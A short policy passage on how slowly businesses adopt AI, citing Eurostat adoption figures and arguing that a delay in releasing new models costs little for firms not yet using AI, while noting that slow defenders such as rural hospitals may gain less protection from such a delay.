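Imitation lag measures when people can use a capability, but most businesses start using AI much later. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. By 2025, ChatGPT had been open to the public for more than two years. The share is probably higher now, since Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. That increase doesn't show how many firms have adopted AI, however.

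The economy as a whole loses less from a short delay when businesses are slow to adopt AI. A business that has not started using AI loses almost nothing if the newest model comes out six months late, because it probably would not have used the model in that time. The delay mainly hurts businesses that already use AI. They can often switch to a better model within days, so a six-month delay means they lose six months of using it.

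But defenders are also slow to adopt AI, while Sanabria expects criminals to adopt it quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them. A six-month lag between models could therefore give a rural hospital much less than six months of protection.
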